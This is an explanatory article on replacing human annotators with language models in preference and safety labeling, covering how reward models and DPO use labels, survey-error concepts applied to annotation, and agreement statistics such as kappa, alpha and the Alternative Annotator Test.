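# Systematic error when language models replace human annotators in preference data

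## How are preference labels made, and what changes when a model makes them?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build chat models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, collect hundreds of thousands of these labels and train on them. They do the same with safety labels, which mark a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless under some standard. Until about 2022, the annotators who assigned these labels were nearly always people. Language models now do much of the labeling, and training on their labels is called AI feedback.

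A chat model learns much of its tone, caution and standard for a good answer from preference labels, so an annotator's consistent bias tends to show up in the model. Human annotators have consistent biases too, so using a model instead replaces one imperfect source with another. Following a single label through the whole process helps show which errors the replacement introduces.

### From a prompt to a changed chat model

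*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer. The two answers form a preference pair, and the choice is the label. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. The annotator may have known the right name, liked the caveat, or trusted the longer reply.

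Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. A single choice teaches very little, though, so the usual next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r$,

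$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that the annotator prefers A is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. Adding ten to every reward would not change these chances, because they depend only on the difference.

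Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The adjustment is larger when the model considered the recorded choice unlikely. A choice it already gave a 95% chance barely changes the scores, while one it gave a 5% chance changes them a lot. Other labels can offset an isolated mistake, but if annotators favour the longer answer in thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

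Next, the chat model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and training without the penalty tends to exploit its flaws. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and replaces the reward with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. Training on each pair makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. Either method makes the chat model more likely to name Ramaphosa and, if enough other pairs also favour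 caveats, to add caveats to answers about other countries.

This arithmetic is the same whoever made the label. The standard formula treats all annotators as sharing one set of preferences, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, according to the same survey. Labels from a single model fit that assumption better, but the reward learned from them describes the model's choices. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability that a human prefers the first answer from the probability that the AI evaluator does. Ordinary training on AI labels fits the second, even if the developer wanted to measure the first.

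### The same choice, made by a model

A model annotator, often called an LLM judge in research papers, receives the two options as text and outputs a number for its choice. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the prompt opens with instructions, sometimes includes a few worked examples, then presents the source text and two candidate answers, and ends with a stub such as "Preferred Summary=" for the model to complete. For summaries of Reddit posts, the short version of the instructions told the model only that it was an expert rater and should output 1 or 2. The long version resembled the guidelines given to human raters and included a rubric, which is a list of criteria, with definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

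The researchers took each label from the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text, rescaled to add up to one, rather than from a written verdict. Because models can favour an answer for its place in the prompt, they ran every pair a second time with the answers swapped and averaged the results. If summary A gets a probability of 0.8 in the first run and 0.4 in the second, the label is 0.6 for A, and the reward model trains on that fraction. A person would have recorded only A or B. The fraction carries more information, but in this case it hides the fact that the model's preference reversed when the order changed. In another variant, the model first writes a comparison of the two answers, which the researchers add to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

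Other developers have a model score the answers. For LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models, a judge model gives each of several candidate answers a whole number from 1 to 10 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. To guard against rewarding length, the team discards pairs in which one answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that scoring answers one at a time produced too many ties between similar answers. They therefore show the model both answers at once, in both orders, and have it score each for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The answer with the higher average score becomes the chosen one.

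That average gives the four qualities equal weight. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a medical application might put correctness first, which would flip some of the labels. A human annotator weighs the qualities in their head, a little differently each time. With a model annotator, the developer can write the weights down and apply them to every pair. This makes the weights easier to inspect, but any mistake in them also applies to every pair.

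### How much of the work the model takes over

TaP replaces human annotators almost entirely with models and uses people only to check samples. Jin and colleagues used China's official catalogue of undergraduate subjects as a list of topics, had GPT-4 write 27,715 prompts, collected answers from 65 models and kept five per prompt, under a rule that always included GPT-4's own. Several models judged the pairs, but the finished preference dataset uses only GPT-4's labels.

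In other datasets, people label some pairs and models label the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 26 million pairs built this way, with models supplying nearly all the labels and human labels guiding the process. In the first stage, which covered roughly a million pairs, people produced "gold" labels and models produced "silver" ones. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Where it failed, the system looked for similar unverified pairs, and a group of language models labelled them, with comparable human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the process moved to a second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs and used no human annotation.

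In a third arrangement, the model makes a suggestion and a person confirms or overrules it. The gold labels of Skywork-Reward-V2 were made in nearly this way. Before a person looked at a pair, a language model described the task, estimated how objective and how controversial the choice was, and drafted a guideline for deciding it. The annotators checked and edited these notes and could consult search engines and other language models, but they had to make the final judgment themselves. Liu and colleagues count the result as human annotation, which is fair in that people were responsible for the judgments. But a model may have strongly influenced the "human" labels in a recent dataset, and how reliably people correct a suggestion they have already seen is a separate question.

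### From Constitutional AI to present practice

AI feedback was first used to produce safety labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles and had it pick the less harmful of two answers, while people still labeled helpfulness. A year later, Cui and colleagues released *UltraFeedback*, in which GPT-4 rated answers from a pool of models. It became a template for open datasets. Also in 2023, Lee and colleagues made the first direct comparison of human and AI feedback. Human raters liked the resulting models about equally on two tasks and judged the AI-feedback model more harmless on a third. Later work has complicated that result.

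The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its training data, which gives the clearest view of current practice. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that for the institute's Tülu 3 models, GPT-4o rated answers from 22 models and the top-rated one became the chosen answer. For the later Olmo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 125,000 pairs with no judge, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations.

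The pairs without a judge are labelled on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer. Qwen3-32B writes the chosen answer, a model about one fiftieth its size writes the rejected one, and nobody compares them. The laboratory's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), applies this rule to all 200,000 prompts in the preference data for its reasoning model. Nearly 12,000 of those prompts come from safety datasets, where the label reflects only which model wrote each answer and so measures safety very indirectly. The justification is that a useful contrast between two answers matters more for training than an excellent answer, and the reasoning model's test scores did improve on average.

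Nvidia uses human preferences to train a judge model, which then replaces the annotator while the chat model learns. The judge described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is built on the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and trained on human preference data and a synthetic safety set. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the data and the design. For every pair of answers that the chat model produces to a prompt, the judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Human annotators could not label pairs fast enough to keep up with training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a successor to the 2023 dataset, also uses a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as its judge. Datasets from separate organisations can therefore share an annotator or use closely related ones.

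*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. Instead, the model being trained grades answers itself, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and writing together. DeepSeek still uses "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its description of the method doesn't give a number.

Models are also used to make safety preference data, as in Nvidia's synthetic set and the Olmo 3 pairs. The LLM-jp-4 team wrote a separate judge prompt for safety so that a model could score those answers too.

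### What a label costs, and what people still do

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labeling one pair of Reddit summaries at 2023 rates. GPT-4 would cost about $0.06 per pair at OpenAI's prices, based on a prompt of 830 tokens (word fragments) and 61 tokens of reasoning, run twice with the summaries in swapped order. A person would have to read 304 words, for which Google's annotation service would charge about $0.67. The estimate leaves out annotator training, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has revisions into 2026, puts a human preference label at $1 to more than $10 and a model's at less than one cent. The gap widens from elevenfold in the first estimate to more than a hundredfold in the second, but the comparison is rough because they price different kinds of work.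 At Lambert's prices, labeling the GPT-judged pairs in Olmo 3 would have cost under $1,250 with a model and at least $125,000 with people.

Labeling with models can still be expensive. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes twenty runs per judge. Jin and colleagues found GPT-4 too expensive to use on every prompt, so they used it only on the prompts it had generated.

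People now tend to work where their labels have the most effect, such as on the examples that train a judge, as at Nvidia, or on the gold set that exposes a reward model's mistakes, as at Skywork. They also build training tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports training on five datasets from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-made data, in areas such as software engineering, chart reading and multi-step use of office tools. In this type of training, the reward comes from an automatic check or a rubric, so no one has to say which of two answers they prefer.

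It is uncertain how far this holds across the industry. Xia and colleagues write that developers are "increasingly" replacing human labels with model ones, which fits the reports above, but they give no overall share. The recipes described here also come from organisations that release their models for download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the leading closed models, have more money to spend on human labels and stronger models to replace them with, so they could use a larger or smaller share of model labels.

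## What does survey research count as error, and how does that apply to labels?

A poll can be wrong because the people who answered it don't represent the population, or because their answers don't match what they think. Survey researchers call everything that makes a survey's estimate differ from the true population value "total survey error". They began building this framework in the 1940s, and it now organises their whole field. It is useful for labels because it separates problems that a single accuracy figure combines.

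### The two branches

Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in a section called *The total survey error framework*, uses the example of a survey on what French adults think about online privacy. The researcher first has to infer each respondent's attitude from their answers, which is a problem of measurement, and then infer the attitudes of all French adults from those of the respondents, which is a problem of representation. A survey with good questions can still give a wrong estimate if the sample is bad, and vice versa.

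A survey can fail to represent its population in three ways. Coverage error arises when some members of the population have no chance of selection, like people without a phone in a phone poll. Sampling error comes from asking only some of the people who could have been asked. Nonresponse biases the result if the selected people who don't answer differ from those who do. Measurement can also fail because a question doesn't capture the concept behind it (a failure of validity), an interviewer influences the answers, or people answer differently by phone than on a web form (a mode effect).

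Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labeling is similar enough to a web survey for these ideas to apply. An annotator sees an item and a fixed set of answers. The question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which response is more helpful?). In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course at the 2026 conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter match the terms one by one. "Who responds?" becomes "Who labels?", and interviewer effects become annotator effects. The table follows that mapping, adds nonresponse and mode effects, and gives an illustrative example for each kind of annotator.

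| Source of error | In a survey | With human annotators | With a model annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A phone poll misses people without phones | A crowdwork site has no members from some countries | The model's training text contains little writing by some groups |
| Sampling | 1,000 adults stand in for all adults | Three annotators label each pair | The developer picks one model out of dozens |
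| Nonresponse | People hang up | Annotators skip pairs that upset them | The model refuses to judge a violent pair |
| Validity | A question about privacy draws answers about crime | "Which is better?" collects opinions on tone when the developer wanted accuracy | The model rewards completeness when the developer wanted accuracy |
| Annotator effects | An interviewer's manner changes the answers | A strict annotator rejects every answer with a joke in it | The model favours its own style in every pair |
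| Mode effects | People admit less to an interviewer than to a web form | Annotators on phones don't scroll to the end of long answers | The model favours whichever answer comes first in the prompt |

The coverage row fits models least well because a language model is not sampled from a population. The measurement rows fit better because models learn from text and labels that people produced, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite studies in which models show many of the response biases known from surveys. The table also shows why human and model labels are hard to compare. Replacing a person with a model changes both the annotator and the mode, since the person reads two answers on a screen and the model receives one long string of text. Even among people, the layout of the screen changes how often they mark a tweet as hate speech.

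Who takes part matters only if taking part is related to the answers people would give. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. The cyclist is more likely to sign up to label photos of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation where others don't. If many annotators are like this, too many photos will be labeled as violations, however carefully each person works.

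In most surveys, people answer questions about themselves. Annotators judge something else, so the developer has to check that the pairs are representative as well as the annotators. The AAPOR course lists missing items as a separate problem from missing annotators. For example, even a perfect annotator contributes nothing on medical answers if they never see a medical question.

Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, a review of the field, write that measuring the components of error separately places a heavy burden on a survey's design, and that most surveys don't do it. They see the total survey error framework's lasting value in planning, when researchers weigh costs against the various errors before collecting data. AAPOR's task force on AI used the same framework to assess language models in survey work in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, published in May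 2026.

### Where labels differ from survey answers

A survey usually estimates a number, such as the share of American adults without health insurance, while preference labels are used to train a reward model to score answers. According to the AAPOR course, survey researchers want a sample that reflects true frequencies, but machine learning engineers often oversample rare cases so that the model has enough examples to learn from. A safety dataset in which half the prompts are harmful badly misstates how often users ask for harmful things, but it may still be right for training.

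Labelling errors that cancel out in an average can still distort a reward model. Suppose annotators favour the longer answer ten percentage points too often in coding pairs and ten points too rarely in medical pairs, with equal numbers of each. The overall share of pairs in which the longer answer is preferred would be exactly right, but a reward model trained on these labels would learn to overvalue length in code and undervalue it in medicine.

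Even random mistakes distort the estimate when a label has only two possible values. Say 90% of people prefer answer A, and annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time. The recorded share for A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the answers falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 82% more precise but doesn't move it towards 90%. This kind of noise weakens the measured preference for A without reversing it, whereas a consistent bias towards the longer answer can reverse it.

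Surveys also collect many answers to each question, while a typical labeling project collects about three labels per item. Three people can't represent a population. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter accept this for single items but want the population's views to be present across the dataset as a whole. In a footnote, they leave open whether that population is the people who use the model or everyone it affects.

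### The same label can be an error or a correction

A label is wrong only relative to its target, which is what the developer wanted it to measure. Suppose a student asks a chat model for the chance of exactly two heads in three coin flips. Answer A says only "3/8". Answer B lists all eight outcomes and picks out the three with exactly two heads, but wrongly gives the chance as 0.35 in the last line. Most crowd workers choose B, while a model annotator chooses A.

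If the target is public preference and the crowd workers resemble the public, the model has made an error, because people prefer B and their preference is the only standard for the correct label.

An expert standard might give the same verdict for a different reason. If maths teachers were asked which answer would teach the student more, they could well choose B because the method is sound and the slip is easy to fix. A panel that cared most about the final result would choose A, so the developer has to specify who the experts were and what question they answered.

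When the target is a written policy, the correct label depends on the policy's wording. The annotation guideline in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) makes correctness the main consideration and uses length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Under this rule A is better, so the model's label is correct and the crowd's is wrong.

A is also better if the target is the correct answer, since 3/8 is 0.375. Without B's mistake, both answers would be correct, and an answer key would give no reason to prefer either. Annotators following the written guideline could still prefer one for its presentation, or record a tie.

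*Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two groups disagreed widely on individual pairs, though much of the disagreement did not show up in a ranking of only six models. A model annotator that matched the experts perfectly would therefore look unreliable when tested against the crowd. Few preference datasets allow this comparison between groups. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains averaged scores without recording who gave them.

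Developers usually test a model annotator against human labels because they have no direct access to the truth. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) show in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that agreement with these labels can rise either because the model gets closer to the truth or because it starts to repeat the labels' mistakes. A developer who adjusted the prompt until the model chose B in the coin example would raise the model's agreement with the crowd but lower its accuracy.

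### Splitting a label into its parts

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn these ideas into a statistical model. They start with tasks that have one true answer per item:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true value. The other terms are errors. $\beta_j$ comes from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational noise, for example from tiredness or distraction.

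The examples come from fact-checking. Two annotators mark a false claim, that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, as "unverifiable" because it is hard to judge ($\beta$). One annotator, who lacks medical knowledge, twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, while the other gets it right both times ($\rho$). An annotator correctly accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but rejects it the second time ($\sigma$).

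Labels are categories, so the sum can't produce them directly. For a label that is either right or wrong, Chew and colleagues place the sum on a hidden scale and convert it into the probability of a correct label with a curve like the Bradley-Terry model's. The same weakness can therefore lower that probability more on some items than on others. With invented numbers and a logistic curve, an easy item at 2 on the scale gets a correct label 88% of the time, and a hard item at 0.5 gets one 62% of the time. An annotator whose tendency subtracts 0.5 labels the easy item correctly 82% of the time and the hard one 50% of the time.

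Many preference and safety questions have no single true answer. For these, Chew and colleagues give each annotator a valid truth of their own:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the reading that the population shares and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s stable departure from it. If one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, neither is mistaken, and their difference is part of $\delta$. The error terms remain because people can also fail by their own standards. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive may keep missing the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss", and that failure is part of $\rho$.

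Chew and colleagues applied both definitions to 500 items from a language task in which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators explained their labels and judged the explanations again two months later. When the researchers counted departures from the group's consensus as errors, the errors varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error under the first definition and lower odds under the second. Whether the errors seemed to come from the items or the people therefore depended on the definition of truth. Four annotators are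 too few to support much of a conclusion about people in general, and the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which makes the ninefold difference partly circular.

Most of these terms can't be separated with a single model annotator. Running the model many times on the same pair estimates $\sigma$, the variation in its label. Averaging the runs removes that noise and leaves one number for the pair, equal to $\mu_j + \delta_{ij} + \beta_j + \rho_i$. More runs can't separate the terms in this sum. If the model consistently prefers the longer answer, that answer may be better, the pair may mislead every annotator, or the model may be biased toward length. Chew and colleagues warn that the terms are hard to separate with few annotators or few repeats, and a single annotator is the extreme case.

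Even $\sigma$ can go unnoticed, because many developers set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The model then always picks the likeliest next word, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this setting hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

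A second annotator at least makes stable tendencies visible. Messing had three model judges rate 141 chat model responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions. None of this variation would have been visible with only one judge. The figures measure how much the judges differ, not which judge is right, and they don't include any error that all three share.

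People can help separate the difficulty of the task from the model's own tendencies. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have two people who didn't help write the answer key do the model's task on a small sample. Suppose the people are one category off on 20% of items and the model on 30%. The method attributes 20/(20 + 30), or two fifths, of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model. This split is rough because it compares error rates without checking whether the people and the model failed on the same items. Even if their rates were equal, it would attribute half the model's errors to the model. Xu and colleagues also count the model's share as random error, although a tendency that a model repeats in every label pushes the labels in one direction and won't average out.

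### Bias, variance and the number of labels

Salganik explains the difference between the two kinds of error by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. Bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Together they give the usual measure of total error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

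Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs, and a model annotator prefers it in 65%. A developer who knows neither number wants to estimate the human rate. A random sample of 400 human labels has no bias and a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 400}$, or about 2.5 percentage points. With 100,000 model labels, the standard error is only 0.15 points, but the bias is 10. The mean squared error is about 6 for the human sample and 100 for the model labels, so the typical errors are 2.5 and 10 points. Even a million model labels would be off by about 10 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 25 human labels.

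At the prices Lambert gives, the 400 human labels would cost $400 or more and the 100,000 model labels up to $1,000, so the better estimate could also be the cheaper one. If the model had a smaller bias and preferred the longer answer in 56% of pairs, the estimate from its labels would be off by about 1 percentage point, and matching it would take roughly 2,500 human labels. Salganik likewise notes that a survey method with a small bias and little variance can beat an unbiased one with high variance.

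The human sample is unbiased only if its annotators represent the people whose preferences the developer wants to know. If the available crowd workers prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, 400 of their labels have a typical error of about 5.6 points, and hiring more of the same workers would not bring it below 5. If the target were instead an expert standard that favors the longer answer in 65% of pairs, the model's estimate of the share would have no bias and the public's would be 10 points off, though the model could still be wrong about many individual pairs.

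The usual margin of error reflects only the scatter, so it doesn't reveal any of this. For the 100,000 model labels it would be about 0.3 points either side of 65%. Messing tested such intervals on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Three judges scored each comparison under five wordings of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the truth. An interval built from one judge and one wording should contain the truth 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time. That was worse than with 100 comparisons, because the extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's own average.

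Four hundred human labels can be enough to estimate a single proportion accurately, but they are far too few to train a reward model to recognize good answers in programming, medicine and everything else users ask about. A developer who needs 100,000 labels may still have to get them from a model, and can use the 400 human labels to estimate that model's bias.

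## What does agreement between model and human labels show?

A few hundred human labels are enough to measure how strongly a model annotator favours longer answers. Researchers more often use such a sample only to calculate how often the model and the people gave the same label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror write in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that many studies don't compare their model labels with human ones. Those that do usually report accuracy, a correlation or an agreement coefficient, none of which has an accepted threshold.

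### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Its weakness is that annotators also agree by luck: two people who flip coins to choose between answers A and B will match on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their overall rate of choosing each one. If both annotators choose A half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

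The same 80% agreement can mean much less when one label is rare. Suppose a person and a model each mark 10% of prompts as harmful. They would agree on 82% of prompts by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 80% therefore gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly below the level expected by chance.

Kappa compares two annotators who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with larger groups and with missing labels, which makes it more practical for crowdsourced data. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, define it as

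$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The numerator, $D_o$, measures how much the annotators disagree, and the denominator, $D_e$, measures how much they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means that annotators disagree systematically. In the balanced A-or-B example, $D_o$ is 0.2 and $D_e$ is 0.5, so alpha is also 0.6. Alpha can also account for the order of the labels. If annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, a disagreement between "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" counts as smaller than one between "A is much better" and "B is much better".

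### People's own disagreement sets the ceiling

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor on one task and excellent on another, because people disagree with each other more on some tasks than on others. Suppose every pair has one answer that most people would choose, and each annotator picks it 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people then agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of pairs. A model that always picked the popular answer would agree with any one person 90% of the time, and could agree more only by copying that person's mistakes. A model with 85% agreement would pick the popular answer more often than a typical annotator does, even though 85% might look mediocre.

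The ceiling on agreement also depends on whether researchers compare the model with an individual annotator or a majority vote. If three annotators each independently pick the more popular of two answers 90% of the time, their majority vote picks it 97% of the time. A model that always gives the popular answer would therefore score 90% against an individual and 97% against the majority.

In an influential early study, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's preferences with people's on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chat models. Excluding ties, they reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people matched each other. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but researchers still compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

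When agreement falls below the ceiling, the cause may be hard questions or the model's own mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested a method for separating the two by comparing GPT-3.5 with the much newer GPT-5 on four tasks from education research, such as sorting learning objectives into six levels and rating the grammar of language learners' sentences. GPT-5 made fewer errors on every task, and almost all of the improvement was in errors that the method attributes to the model. The error it attributes to the task changed by less than 1%.

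Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that better models can't remove the ambiguity of a task. That may be true, but the formula would produce much of this stability anyway. Suppose people err on 10% of items and a model errs on 40%. The method attributes 10/(10 + 40) of the model's errors to the task, which is 8% of all items, and the remaining 32% to the model. If a better model errs on 30% of items, the task's part falls only to 7.5% of all items, while the model's part falls to 22.5%, whatever the reason for the improvement.

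Their distinction between near and distant errors avoids this problem. A near error is in the category next to the correct one, and a distant error is at least two categories away. People's overall agreement did not predict how well the models did on the four tasks, but the models did worse on tasks where people made more distant errors. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the distinction is useful for preference labels, because percentage agreement counts a slight misjudgment of strength and a reversal of the winner equally.

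### Agreement doesn't show which way the errors lean

Suppose two model annotators label the same 100 pairs of answers, and that people preferred the longer answer in 50 of them. Each model agrees with the human labels on 80 pairs. In its 20 misses, the first model picks the longer answer 10 times and the shorter answer 10 times, while the second picks the longer answer all 20 times.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
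|---|---|---|
| Matches with people | 80 | 80 |
| Misses in favour of the longer answer | 10 | 20 |
| Misses in favour of the shorter answer | 10 | 0 |
| Longer answer chosen, out of 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Correcting for chance doesn't help distinguish the two models. People chose the longer answer half the time, so the expected agreement is 50% however often a model chooses it, and kappa is the same for both models. Alpha differs by only 0.02, which is too small to separate from noise in a sample of this size.

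The two sets of labels would still train different reward models. Model 1's labels make preferences look weaker than they are, but the longer answer wins no more often than it does in human labels. In Model 2's labels, the longer answer wins 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward advantage of 0.85 for the longer answer, whereas people on average give it none. A developer could discover this from the same 100 human labels by counting how many of the model's errors favor the longer answer and how many favor the shorter one.

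### Models can agree with each other and still be wrong

Models can agree with each other more closely than people do. For the dataset TaP, Jin and colleagues asked three PhD students to choose the better of two answers to each of 300 Chinese prompts, and compared their choices with those of GPT-4 and five models from 2024. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of pairs and with the models on 74% to 90%, while the models agreed with each other on 90% to 96%.

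The last range does not directly measure accuracy, even though it looks like the best result. Two models that always chose the longer answer would agree on every pair but would be right only when the longer answer was better.

A rough calculation suggests that the models in TaP made some of the same mistakes, or shared tastes that the students didn't have. Write each annotator's accuracy on a two-way choice as $(1 + c)/2$, so that $c$ is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect annotator. If errors are independent, annotators $i$ and $j$ agree with probability $(1 + c_i c_j)/2$. The students' average agreement with each other, 78%, gives $c^2 = 0.57$ for a student. Their average agreement with the models, 83%, gives 0.66 for the product of a student's $c$ and a model's. So $c^2$ for a model is about 0.76, and two models should agree on 88% of pairs if their errors are independent. They actually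 agreed on 93%. The calculation ignores ties, which the students could also record, and it relies on only three students.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues replace the agreement figure with a yes-or-no test of whether a model is a reasonable alternative to hiring another person. They recommend having human annotators label 50 to 100 items, and the test needs at least three annotators.

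The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Say three experts compare chat responses, and the researchers leave out the first. For each pair, they calculate what share of the other two experts chose the same response as the model, and what share chose the same response as the absent expert. If both of the others chose B, a model that chose B scores 1 and an absent expert who chose A scores 0. The researchers then compute two proportions. $\rho^f$ is the share of pairs on which the model scored at least as high as the expert, and $\rho^h$ is the share on which the expert scored at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both. The null hypothesis is

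$$\rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon$ allows for the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. If a paired t-test rejects the null hypothesis, the model "wins" against that annotator. The researchers repeat the test for every annotator and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

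The model can win even if it does worse than the absent expert. Suppose it scores higher than the expert on 10% of pairs, lower on 25%, and the same on the rest. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.75 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. This 15-percentage-point gap is within the 20-point allowance, so the model would win with enough pairs.

The test also defines quality as closeness to the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels with fixed categories, an annotator scores best by always giving the majority's label. A model would therefore score lower each time it disagreed with the majority, even when it had good reasons.

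They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only one in which annotators choose between chat models' responses. Its experts agreed on 66% of comparisons, with ties allowed as a third option. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.49. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time, but in the main experiment it didn't win against any of the experts.

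This result doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because a model can fail either because it is bad or because the human labels are too few and too inconsistent to show that it is good. Only about two experts labeled each comparison, so leaving one out usually left a single person as the standard. A single person is a noisy standard when people disagree, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that models are less likely to pass under these conditions.

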